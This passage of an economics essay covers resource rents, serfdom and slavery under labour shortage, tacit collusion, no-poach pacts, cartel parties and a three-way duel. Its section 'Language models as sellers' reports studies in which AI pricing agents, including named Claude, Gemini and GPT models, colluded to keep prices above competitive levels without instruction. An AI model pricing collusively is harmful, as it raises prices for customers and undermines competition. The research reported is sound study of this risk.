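Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo had combined two very different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies ran most of the oil industry in developing countries and took much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry, and prices soared. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data, allowing for a change around 1980, and found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies after that date but not before it. This is a good reply, because the theory concerns money that reaches the ruler, and before the 1970s much of the oil profit didn't. It also means the evidence for a curse comes from a few decades and a limited number of countries.

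The dispute has since narrowed, but researchers haven't settled it. Defenders of the resource curse theory now claim only that oil helps existing dictatorships survive. Oil does not seem to bring down established democracies such as Norway. Menaldo argues in *The Institutions Curse* (2016) that cause and effect run largely the other way, because rulers of weak states who can't collect taxes turn to drilling instead. Both could be true, since a ruler might start drilling because he can't collect taxes and then, with oil revenue, never need to learn how.

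Foreign patrons can free a ruler from depending on his subjects in much the same way. Tilly observed that many twentieth-century states got weapons and training from the United States or the Soviet Union. Their rulers could build strong armies without first bargaining with the population, and those armies often came to dominate the country. The superpowers' rivalry helped these rulers, but it may have left their subjects with less leverage than European peasants once had.

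### Wealth that can leave

The pearl merchants had leverage partly because their boats could sail to another ruler's port. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, traces this idea to the eighteenth century, when owners could move a growing share of wealth abroad. Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed the change because rulers who seized property or taxed it too heavily would drive wealth away. Farmers lacked this protection because they couldn't move their land.

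Suppose a ruler needs 80 coins a year from a farmer and a merchant who each earn 100. The merchant could move to a neighbouring country that would tax him 10, and moving would cost him the equivalent of 5 a year. The ruler can therefore tax him at most 15, and takes the other 65 from the farmer. If the neighbour cuts its tax to 4 to attract merchants, the ruler has to lower the merchant's tax to 9 and raise the farmer's to 71. Competition between the two rulers has helped the merchant at the farmer's expense, even though the ruler now depends more on the farmer's money.

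The threat that wealthy people would send their money abroad had once restrained bad rulers, but Hirschman thought that by the 1970s it had become an obstacle to governments that wanted to introduce overdue reforms. The effect may be smaller than he feared for personal income taxes, since Scheve and Stasavage found no link between top rates and restrictions on moving capital across borders. Studies of company taxes commonly do find such a link.

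Some eighteenth-century writers hoped that people would become as mobile as money. In 1778 the French economist Turgot wrote that America's offer of asylum to the oppressed would force European governments to be just. Hirschman thought that mass emigration in the nineteenth century may have helped democracy in Europe. But emigration was an option only for people whose rulers let them leave and who could pay for the voyage.

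## When being needed brings coercion: serfdom and slavery

Being needed does not by itself protect people. Plantation owners could not grow sugar or cotton without slaves, and many lords could not live off their land without serfs. Both used force to keep their workers, and sometimes used more of it when workers became harder to find.

### Why plentiful land can lead to serfdom

Russian peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a century later. The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, an early version of his 1970 article, traced the change to a shortage of workers. Moscow was fighting long wars and could not pay its army out of taxes, so it gave soldiers land and expected peasants to work it. But Russia was also conquering better land along the Volga, and peasants left the centre of the country in large numbers. Soldiers had no income without peasants to work their estates.

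At first the landowners competed for peasants. The great magnates could offer privileges and protection, so they outbid the soldiers and wanted peasants to remain free to move. The soldiers wanted the government to stop peasants from moving. When leaders of the gentry negotiated in 1610 and 1611 to put a Polish prince on the throne, they demanded a clause forbidding peasants to move. By then the magnates had lost much of their power, and the government sided with the soldiers.

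Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain on free land and needs 50 to live. To hire the family, a landowner with similar land has to offer 100 sacks, which leaves him nothing. If the law ties the family to his estate, he can take 50. Now suppose the population grows until land is scarce and another family adds only 52 sacks to the harvest. Competition for work pushes pay down to 52, so binding the family would gain him only 2 sacks. Domar concluded that population growth can free serfs "provided they stay poor", because their lords then gain too little from holding them.

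In the simplest version of the argument, a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. The American North had free land and free farmers, and few landlords there lived off other people's labour.

Domar showed that slavery can survive even when free people work better, though many people expected it to die out for that reason. Suppose a free worker produces 12 coins' worth of goods and costs 8 in wages, while a slave produces 9 and costs 3 to keep. The owner makes 4 from the free worker and 6 from the slave, so he keeps the slave even though the country produces less.

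Domar admitted that his argument can't predict when serfdom will appear, because it doesn't explain what governments do. Plentiful land produces free farmers unless somebody with power intervenes. He also admitted that his argument doesn't explain what happened in England after the Black Death.

### One plague, two outcomes

The Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of people in Europe and the Middle East within about five years, according to Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama's *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2020). The plague left fields and buildings intact, so the survivors had much more land each.

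Real wages rose sooner in some places than in others. In England, they fell by about 20 percent in the first two years, as trade broke down and prices rose, and then climbed until the middle of the fifteenth century. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87 percent between 1348 and 1350, and those of skilled workers by 27 percent. These figures come mainly from building sites and large farms, and nobody knows how many days a year people worked, so ordinary incomes probably rose by less than the later English wage rates suggest.

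Governments tried to hold wages down. English wage limits worked fairly well in the 1350s but then lost their effect. Florence let wages rise in the city but not in the countryside, and fined people who left their farms to look for work. As food prices rose sharply, real wages fell for rural labourers and rose for city workers.

Serfdom had largely disappeared from western Europe by the early sixteenth century. Population fell in Poland, Brandenburg, Pomerania and East Prussia as it had in the west, but lords there gradually imposed serfdom on what had been one of the freest peasantries in Europe. That freedom had come from a shortage of labour. Munro (2013), in *Late-Medieval Peasant Serfdom*, explains that eastern lords in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries had to promise German settlers freedom, or they would not have come. Many native peasants had no such freedom. The settlers could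 have stayed at home, but their descendants already lived on the lords' land.

### Brenner and his critics

The historian Robert Brenner (1976), in *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe*, used this contrast to argue against historians who explained the end of serfdom by supply and demand. A shortage of peasants gives lords as good a reason to deny freedom as it gives peasants to demand it. Brenner thought the outcome depended on which side was stronger.

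In western Germany, villagers had managed common land together for generations. Many villages chose their own magistrates and won written charters that limited what lords could demand. Two or more lords often shared a village, which gave the peasants more freedom to act, much as Simmel's vassals gained from having several lords. Eastern villages were smaller and usually had one lord, whose agent often ran the village.

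In the west, the contest could be close, as it was in Catalonia. After the plague, Catalan lords passed laws to restrict peasants' movement, and well into the fifteenth century they seemed likely to succeed. The peasants raised armies and fought until 1486, when a settlement gave them personal freedom and permanent rights to their land in return for fixed dues. English lords charged impossibly high fees for permission to leave and tried to keep wages low, but by 1400 peasants had defeated them by fleeing and revolting.

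Brenner's essay started a long debate. Heide Wunder, a historian of Prussia, replied that he had underrated the village communities of eastern Germany. If she was right, weak villages can't explain much of the difference. John Hatcher, whose work Munro summarises, argued that English custom fixed many serfs' rents even before the plague, so lords could extract less from them than Brenner supposed.

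Other historians give more importance to towns, which were larger and more numerous in the west. By custom, a serf who lived in a town for a year and a day became free. Brenner doubted that towns could have absorbed many serfs, since they rarely held more than a tenth of the population and their guilds kept outsiders out of skilled trades. The large towns of Brandenburg, Pomerania and Prussia did not object when nobles asked them to pass laws against runaways. Munro finds the argument logical but sees little evidence for it, especially in England.

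A runaway serf might find refuge with another lord who had empty fields, as well as in a town. Domar suggested that English landowners who had lost most of their peasants would have welcomed free movement, while those who had lost few would have opposed it. This could explain why landowners never united behind a return to serfdom. If this guess is right, rivalry between lords helped free the peasants.

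### When scarcity increases force

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models how a shortage of workers can lead to either more force or less. A lord first decides how much harm he will be able to do to a worker who refuses his terms, for example by hiring guards, confiscating documents or paying for friendly judges. He then offers terms. A worker who refuses suffers the harm and escapes to whatever else he can find, so the lord only has to offer something slightly better than being harmed and leaving.

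Suppose a good harvest is worth V coins to the lord, the worker could get E by leaving unharmed, and the lord threatens harm worth g. Refusing therefore gets the worker E − g. Harder work makes a good harvest more likely, and its probability is a. With a convenient formula for the cost of effort, the lord has to pay 10a + E − g after a good harvest. After a bad one he pays nothing and punishes the worker. If the threat costs him g²/20 to maintain, his expected profit is

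a(V − 10a − E + g) − g²/20.

If the lord threatens one more coin's worth of harm, he saves a coin in pay whenever the harvest is good. This saves him a on average and costs him about g/10, so he adds force until g = 10a. He chooses the amount of effort in the same way, which gives a = (V − E)/10. The harm he threatens is therefore V − E, the gap between what a harvest is worth to him and what the worker could get elsewhere.

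| | Before a plague | Afterwards, with good alternatives | Afterwards, with poor alternatives and strong demand for grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a good harvest (V) | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Worker's exit option (E) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Harm the lord threatens (g) | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| What the threat costs the lord | 1.8 | 1.25 | 3.2 |
| Chance of a good harvest | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Pay after a good harvest | 4 | 6 | 5 |
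| Worker's overall result (E − g) | −2 | 1 | −3 |

The plague made food scarcer, which raised the value of a worker's output (V), and made workers scarcer, which improved their options elsewhere (E). Whether the use of force rises or falls depends on whether V or E increases more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that E increased more in much of western Europe, so force fell there. In the east, towns were few and weak, which limited workers' options, while western demand for grain raised the value of their output.

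In the last column, the worker earns more after a good harvest than he did before the plague, but he is still worse off because he works harder and faces heavier punishment when the harvest fails. High pay is therefore weak evidence that a coerced worker is doing well.

The worker's overall result in this example is 2E − V. Each extra coin that his exit option is worth raises his result by two, because it also leads the lord to use less force. Each extra coin that his work is worth to the lord lowers it by one. Greater need did nothing for a citizen who couldn't leave in the citizen's game, but it makes the worker worse off here because the lord can buy more force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that coerced workers therefore have a reason to learn skills they could use elsewhere and to avoid getting better at their current jobs.

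The cost of force also affects how much of it a lord uses. Suppose royal officers start returning runaways, so that the same threat costs the lord a sixth less. With the numbers in the first column, he raises the threat from 6 to 9, and the worker's result falls from −2 to −5. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse or leave, and their ability to do so depends partly on how much the powerful are willing to spend to stop them.

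Rival lords raise E if they hire runaways on better terms, as the Russian magnates did, and lower it if they coerce runaways too. Suppose free work is worth 7 coins, but a third of runaways end up with another lord who also threatens 6 coins of harm. The exit option is then worth only 4. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that lords don't compete to attract workers, which fits a slave plantation better than England in 1400. Lords can also agree to return each other's runaways, or pass laws against hiring away each other's workers.

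### Evidence from Estonia

Western and eastern Europe differed in so many ways that comparing them can't settle which effect was stronger. *Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) compares manors within Estonia, where German-speaking landowners ruled over Estonian serfs. Plague and war between 1710 and 1712 killed more than half the population. Some manors lost nobody to the plague and others lost every serf, and Raster found little in earlier local conditions that predicted which manors would suffer most.

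Written agreements recorded how many days a week each household had to work for its lord. By 1732, lords whose manors had lost more people demanded more days for the same amount of land. A typical difference in population loss was associated with about 8 percent more labour. An estimate based on recorded plague deaths is nearer 20 percent, but has a wide margin of error. Raster found similar but weaker effects after two earlier plagues.

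These results fit Domar's argument in a place where serfs had few alternatives, because lords controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways. The effect was also stronger where serfs had fewer alternatives. After Estonia abolished serfdom in 1816–19, peasants could legally move, and those who did generally went to manors that demanded less work.

### Did need at least keep slaves alive?

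A second bidder raises the price of a slave, but the seller gets the money, so competition between buyers did not help slaves as it helped the worker with two possible buyers in the bargaining game. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a market in slaves makes the slaves worse off because it moves them to more productive owners, who use more force.

A defender of the dependence claim can argue that owners had a reason to keep slaves alive, as farmers do with livestock, but only where replacing a slave cost more than the owner gained by overworking him. Suppose a slave earns his owner 6 coins a year for 20 years under a lighter regime, or 10 coins a year for 8 years under one that kills him. If a replacement costs 40 coins, the owner makes 4 coins a year from the lighter regime and 5 from the deadly one, after paying for replacements. If a replacement costs 80, he makes 2 from the lighter regime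 and nothing from the deadly one. The owner needs labour equally in both cases, but he depends on this particular slave's survival only when a replacement costs 80.

Jewish communities also seem to have been safer where they were harder to replace during the Black Death, when many Christians blamed them for the disease. Jedwab and colleagues report that about half of the Jewish communities in at least 363 cities were massacred or expelled. Cities that lost more residents to the plague were less likely to persecute Jews, probably because the survivors had more need of Jews' skills. This protection was stronger where Jews worked as moneylenders, and it disappeared where other lenders were nearby.

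The history of American slavery broadly fits the same reasoning. Slave ships brought about 400,000 people to mainland North America, where nearly four million were enslaved by 1860. They brought more than two million to the British Caribbean, where only about 670,000 were enslaved in 1834. Caribbean planters could buy more people to replace those who died, and many did. But growing sugar was also much deadlier than growing tobacco or cotton, tropical diseases killed many people, and the enslaved population of North America was growing well before legal imports ended in 1808.

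Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade is a better comparison, because it made enslaved workers harder to replace on islands that kept growing the same crop. Some planters gave pregnant women lighter work and rewarded mothers whose children survived. Even so, the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from about 775,000 in 1807 to about 670,000 in 1834. It fell partly because the people brought there before the ban were ageing, but the higher cost of replacing slaves did not make the plantations safe.

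In the United States, the end of slave imports helped keep slave prices high, which gave owners more reason both to feed enslaved people and to sell them. Between 1790 and 1860, owners and traders moved about a million enslaved people to the newer cotton states and broke up many of their families.

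## Tacit collusion: rivals who stop competing without agreeing to

The two bakers who undercut each other down to $2 a loaf end up earning nothing, though each would have made $80 a day if both had stayed at $6. They can get back to $6 without a secret meeting. One morning a baker puts a $6 sign in her window and leaves it there. The baker across the street sees it and knows that if he charged $5.90, he would get every customer today, but she would cut her price tomorrow. So he puts up a $6 sign too, and their customers pay as much as they did when the town had one baker.

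The bakers need their customers' money as much as before, and every customer can still cross the street to the other bakery. But a rival gives a weaker party a better alternative only by offering better terms, and neither baker does that any more.

### When undercutting doesn't pay

Suppose n bakers with the same costs all charge $6 and split a daily profit of π equally, so each makes π/n. In this town, π is $160. A baker who charges slightly less makes almost all of π today. The others then drop their prices to cost and keep them there, so he makes nothing from tomorrow onwards.

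His choice depends on how much he cares about later profits. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is what a dollar tomorrow is worth to him today. If he keeps his price at $6, his profits are worth

π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = (π/n) / (1 − δ).

Undercutting is worth π. Keeping the price up is at least as good when (π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| | Two bakers | Ten bakers |
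|---|---|---|
| Each baker's daily profit at $6 | $80 | $16 |
| Value of staying at $6, if δ = 0.8 | $400 | $80 |
| Value of undercutting | $160 | $160 |
| Lowest δ at which the price holds | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues derive this condition in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission. The profit π cancels out, so how much customers lose doesn't affect whether the arrangement lasts. The threat is also believable, because no baker can gain by charging a different price once all the others charge $2.

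The condition is easy to meet. Someone who values next year's money at 95 percent of this year's has a daily discount factor of about 0.9999, and by this formula about 7,000 bakers could keep bread at $6. Real bakers don't manage that, so something other than impatience must usually stop them. The formula assumes that they all know which price to charge, see every discount by the next morning and have the same costs, and that nobody else opens a bakery. Ivaldi and colleagues accept that theory can show where collusion could last but is little help in predicting whether a particular industry will settle into it.

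### What keeps prices up and what brings them down

Quick retaliation helps collusion. With the same annual discount factor of 0.95, sellers who can change prices only every two years have a discount factor of 0.90 between price changes, just enough for ten of them to collude. If they can change prices only every three years, it falls to 0.86, enough for seven. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the US government used this effect when it bought vaccines in bulk. Each contract was larger and the next one was further away, so a company had more to gain by undercutting, and its rivals had to wait longer to punish it.

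Secret discounts make collusion harder. Suppose the bakers can't see each other's prices, and on some days a fair in the next town draws all the customers away. A baker who sells nothing can't tell whether his rival undercut him or the customers went to the fair. If he never retaliates, his rival can cheat without being punished, but if he retaliates after every day without sales, he will sometimes start a price war when nobody cheated. If two bakers respond to any day without sales with a permanent price war, the lowest discount factor that sustains collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.625 when one day in five has no customers. When more than half the days have none, the bakers can't sustain collusion however patient they are.

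High prices also attract new bakers. If a newcomer is likely to arrive soon and sell at cost, the existing bakers have less future profit to protect, so each has more reason to undercut the others now.

Unequal costs can remove the reason to collude. Suppose one baker makes a loaf for $2 and her rival makes one for $4. In a price war, she can charge just under $4, sell 60 loaves and make almost $120 a day. If they both charged $6 and split the sales evenly, she would make only $80. Her rival would have to leave her at least three-quarters of the sales to make colluding worthwhile for her, and they would still disagree about the price, because the most profitable price is $6 for her and $7 for him.

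American and European law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but generally lets each of them decide independently to charge what the others charge. The ban still helps customers, because sellers find it harder to coordinate prices they can't discuss. Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, models sellers who all expect one another to match a price rise but don't know who should raise prices first or by how much. Their price settles above the competitive level but below the highest they could have sustained. Governments can also block mergers that would leave too few sellers.

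### Employers who don't bid for each other's workers

Adam Smith thought that employers everywhere were "in a sort of tacit, but constant and uniform combination" to keep wages from rising. An employer who paid more faced the disapproval of his neighbours, which could punish him in place of a price war. Smith also saw that employers could hold out longer than workers, since a manufacturer could live for a year or two on his savings, while many workers could not last a week without a job.

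Smith was reporting his impressions, and tacit agreements leave little evidence. The two cases economists have measured best were not tacit. Executives agreed to one, and state legislatures enforced the other.

From 2005 or earlier until 2009, eight American technology and film companies secretly promised not to recruit each other's workers. Google had such pacts with Apple and Intel, and Apple had others with Adobe and Pixar, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive*. Apple kept a "Do Not Call List" of companies whose employees its recruiters could not approach.

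Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, compared salaries at these companies with those at similar ones, before and after a federal investigation ended the pacts. He estimates that the pacts lowered pay by 5.6 percent. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the loss at about $28,000 per worker over five years and at least $3.1 billion in total. The companies paid $435 million in damages, which was probably far less than they saved on pay.

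These engineers had about as strong a bargaining position as workers can have, because their employers badly needed them and they could still quit or apply to a rival. The pacts mainly stopped the rival from contacting them first, yet that was enough to cost them a noticeable part of their pay. The companies also coordinated explicitly. Gibson quotes a 2005 email in which Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, asked Eric Schmidt, his counterpart at Google, to stop a recruiter. Schmidt apologised and said that Google would fire the recruiter within the hour, and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

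Planters in the American South found it harder to avoid competing. After the Civil War they bid fiercely against one another for Black workers, who were now free to leave. One Louisiana sugar planter warned that by doing so, planters were putting themselves at the "mercy and power" of their workers. Soon after federal troops left and planters regained political power, southern states began passing laws against "enticement", which meant hiring a worker under contract to someone else.

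The laws punished the new employer rather than the worker. *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (Naidu 2010) describes an Alabama farmer who hired a man without knowing that he already had a contract. The state's highest court ruled in 1885 that ignorance was no defence. In 1911 a Black worker in North Carolina quit over his wages, and his old employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court.

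Naidu estimated from the work histories of 172 Black farmers in one Arkansas county that doubling the maximum fine from $126 to $252 cut a sharecropper's chance of moving in a given year from 17 to 12 percent. Across the southern states, a 10 percent higher fine lowered farm wages by only about 0.1 percent, but those were mostly the wages of day labourers, whom the laws hardly covered. Black farm workers who had spent their careers under higher fines also saw their pay rise less as they aged, probably because they had received fewer outside offers.

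The Arkansas fine changed only twice in the period, so the estimate for moving depends on very few events. Still, the history counts against Smith's view that employers everywhere avoid competing for workers. Each of the thousands of planters could gain by hiring a neighbour's sharecropper at harvest time, and disapproval did not stop them, so they needed courts to prevent it.

### Parties that share power

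In 1995 the political scientists Richard Katz and Peter Mair argued that the main parties in many Western European countries had come to resemble a cartel. Parties relied more on public subsidies and less on their members, and most of them could expect a turn in government. Losing an election therefore hurt a party less than it once had, and fighting hard over a divisive issue could threaten a comfortable arrangement.

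Austria's two largest parties governed together for much of the period after 1945 and divided jobs in state-owned companies between their supporters. In Switzerland, the same four parties held the seven government seats in the same proportions from 1959 to 2003. These arrangements were explicit, since parties negotiate coalitions and pass subsidies into law. Only the avoidance of issues is tacit, and it is the hardest part to prove. For decades the main parties in many countries said little about European integration in national elections, but this may be because most voters cared more about other things.

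Herbert Kitschelt, another political scientist, objected that parties have too much to gain by breaking ranks. Bakers who collude make more money between them, but parties can't create extra votes, so each gains only what another loses. Katz and Mair can reply that parties still have money and jobs to share. In a 2006 study, Susan Scarrow found little evidence that public subsidies kept new parties out.

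Parties that collude can also lose votes to challengers. The Austrian Freedom Party won 5 percent of the vote in 1983 and 27 percent in 1999, partly by attacking the two big parties for sharing out jobs between them. Katz and Mair had expected challengers of this kind. The Freedom Party gave dissatisfied voters an alternative, but it also campaigned against immigrants, many of whom could not vote. Renewed competition did not protect these immigrants and may well have made their position worse.

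### Petrol stations with pricing software

Software can watch rivals' prices all day and respond within minutes, which removes two of the main obstacles to collusion. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn to collude without being told to. The programs used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and keeps track of how well each has worked. After competing for a very long time, two of these programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and then both raised their prices again.

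Other researchers disputed what this showed. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites work suggesting such programs may end up with high prices because they stop experimenting too soon, not because they have learned to punish. The programs also needed so much practice that few real shops could have used them.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often or reacting to rivals faster. About a fifth of stations changed in at least two such ways within four weeks. Adopters might differ from other stations in ways unrelated to the software, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand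 to isolate the software's effect.

Clark and Ershov (2023), an earlier summary with the same title by two of the study's authors, put the average increase in margins at about 15 percent. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition rather than by making stations more efficient. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station adopted the software, by almost 40 percent. Stations in these areas became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no quicker to match a price rise.

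Germany requires petrol stations to publish their prices to help drivers find cheap fuel, but this also lets every station see a rival's discount immediately. The study can't show whether neighbouring stations had bought the same software, which matters legally.

### Language models as sellers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can set prices without long practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two of them run competing firms. Each model received both firms' past prices, its own firm's past sales, and a plain-language instruction to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or the fact that the rival was a machine. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

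Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions repeated the importance of long-term profit, the firms earned almost as much as a monopoly would. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned selling more by charging less. To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, after which the model charged more. An August 2026 revision of the study found similar results with the newer GPT-5.2.

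Adding sellers usually helps customers, but not at every step. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used copies of one open-source model as the sellers in a market. Prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. With two sellers, the markup fell from 22 to 10 percent when one pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one received less information about its rival's prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

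Lee tested four sellers at a time, using the cheapest model from each of four companies with its reasoning set as low as possible. The competitive price in this market was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows the share of the extra profit available from perfect collusion that the sellers captured over the last 50 of 200 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of the extra profit |
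|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers failed to collude, but their customers paid the most of all. The sellers' prices drifted so high that many customers bought nothing, which hurt the sellers too. A weak party can therefore do badly when rivals neither compete nor collude well.

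Mixing models did not reliably help customers. The market with one of each model came close to the competitive price, but the mixture of Gemini and Claude was the most collusive of all. As a group, the mixed markets were not significantly more competitive than the others. The threat of retaliation doesn't fully explain the high prices. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five. A seller that charged slightly less than Gemini usually faced no retaliation and earned more than Gemini did.

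In other set-ups the effect disappears. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a market like the one with two bakers, where the cheaper seller takes every customer. Models that named a price in every round after reading the full price history kept prices high, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. Models that received a summary every 25 rounds and chose a range of prices to draw from moved towards the competitive price. In the same study, most older learning programs eventually became competitive, though some needed millions of rounds.

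These experiments show that language models can collude without being asked to. They are a poor guide to how common such collusion will be, because the results change with the model, the wording of the prompt, the number of sellers and the information each seller receives. In real markets, customers can also complain and managers can overrule the software.

### What the law forbids

Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that in most countries, a company doesn't break competition law by independently deciding to use pricing software, even if prices rise. The legal test is whether there is an agreement, and there isn't one in the usual sense when two programs respond to each other's public prices.

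The best-known American case involves something closer to an agreement. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents, which it used to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to stop using competitors' recent private data to set rents.

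A federal court has approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million in renters' own lawsuits, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Other claims continue, including those of a group of states, which argues that the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage does not end its case (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In Washington, D.C., a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's lawsuit, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

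Las Vegas hotels won a similar case in August 2025, when a federal appeals court ruled that buying the same pricing software did not by itself restrain competition. The guests who sued had not claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information.

In 2025, New York barred landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several landlords to coordinate what they charge. California passed a law the same year that covers all industries. It forbids companies to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce anyone into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends.

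Both laws deal with tools that competitors share. Two bakers would probably break neither law if they used different language models that read only the prices in shop windows. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing software in simulated markets and flag programs that punish every price cut. The newer experiments suggest this would be difficult, since the same model can compete or collude depending on a few words of instruction. Punishing whichever seller raised prices first could also miss the sellers that profited most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high, while DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and earned more.

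### How many rivals does a weak party need?

In both the experiments and the formula, collusion is harder to sustain with more rivals, but no number of rivals ensures competition in every setting. Five sellers were enough to bring prices close to the competitive level in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, while four Claude sellers in Lee's experiment charged nearly the monopoly price. Even thousands of planters were not enough to ensure competition once a court could fine any of them for making an offer.

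A weak party is better off with one rival who gains by competing than with several who don't. A baker who can make a loaf for $2 when it costs her rival $4 will not accept half of the market at $6, so two bakers may be enough for competition. A newcomer with no customers has little to lose from a price war. A company that needs money this month may cut its prices even if it expects its rivals to retaliate. These rivals don't have to care about the weak party, but they must be able to make it an offer, which the enticement laws and the no-poaching pacts prevented.

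Weak parties can sometimes make it more attractive for rivals to undercut each other. Suppose the town's bread buyers hold a sealed auction every five years for all their bread instead of buying it loaf by loaf. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a baker's discount factor between auctions is 0.77. By the formula, four equal bakers could still keep the price at $6, but five could not. The buyers would have to organise, stick to the contract and put up with one baker for five years. People who need a flat or a job by the end of the month can't use this method because they can't wait for the next auction.

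## What rivalry does to parties no rival needs

Landlords and petrol stations that stop competing still need their customers' money, so those customers gain as soon as one seller starts competing again. A bystander has nothing the rivals need, so none of them makes it an offer, however fiercely they compete. It might still benefit if the rivals are too busy fighting each other to attack it, if each stops the other from harming it, or if something they provide for their own supporters also reaches it.

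### A duel between three people

Smith, Brown and Jones fight a duel with pistols. Smith always hits his target, Brown hits 80 percent of the time and Jones 50 percent. In the version in Carl Lee's *Triple Duel* (1999), they draw lots to decide the firing order and keep to it until only one of them is alive. Each may aim wherever he likes, including at the ground.

Smith shoots at Brown, because he would rather face Jones, who hits 50 percent of the time, than Brown, who hits 80 percent of the time. Brown shoots at Smith, who will otherwise kill him on his next turn. Jones does best by firing into the ground. If he killed Brown, Smith would certainly kill him, and if he killed Smith, Brown would get the first shot at him. By waiting, he gets the first shot at whoever survives.

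Since Jones wastes his early shots, only the order in which Smith and Brown fire matters, and each is equally likely to go first. If Smith goes first, he kills Brown. If Brown goes first, he kills Smith 80 percent of the time, and otherwise Smith kills Brown. So Smith wins their fight with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and Brown with probability 0.4.

Against Smith, Jones gets a single shot, so he survives half the time. Against Brown, he may get several. If x is his chance of beating Brown when he fires first, then x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × x, because he either hits at once or both men miss and they start again. This gives x = 5/9. The chances of survival are therefore:

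- Smith: 0.6 × 1/2 = 30%
- Brown: 0.4 × 4/9 = 18%
- Jones: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 5/9 = 52%

Jones, the worst shot, has the best chance of surviving, but his advantage is much smaller if the duellists draw lots again before every shot. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, put the chances in that version at 29 percent for Smith, 35 percent for Brown and 36 percent for Jones, who is now better off shooting at Smith than at the ground.

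The result seems favorable to the weak, though it comes from a case in which Jones still has a pistol and shoots fairly well. The next table uses the first set of rules and makes him a worse shot.

| Jones's hit rate | Smith survives | Brown survives | Jones survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| 20% | 48% | 30% | 22% |
| 10% | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

A player who never hits also has no chance of winning under the general formulas in Ferguson, *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*. Smith and Brown still shoot at each other first, so a harmless Jones lives until their fight is over, when the winner can kill him at no risk. If the rules let the winner stop shooting, Jones survives only if the winner decides to spare him. The rivalry delays Jones's death in every row of the table, but his chance of surviving to the end comes from his ability to shoot the winner.

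One advantage of being harmless is that a winner who gains nothing from Jones's death can safely spare him. If Jones could shoot, the winner might feel forced to kill him.

The two best shots don't have to fight first, either. Suppose the hit rates are 100, 90 and 80 percent, and everyone loses if all three fire into the ground in a row. If the worst shot goes last, the other two can both hold their fire and leave him to shoot at someone. This is an equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing only his own plan. The worst shot then has about an 8 percent chance of winning, compared with 81 percent if the other two fight. Tacit collusion can therefore hurt him, much as it hurts a customer.

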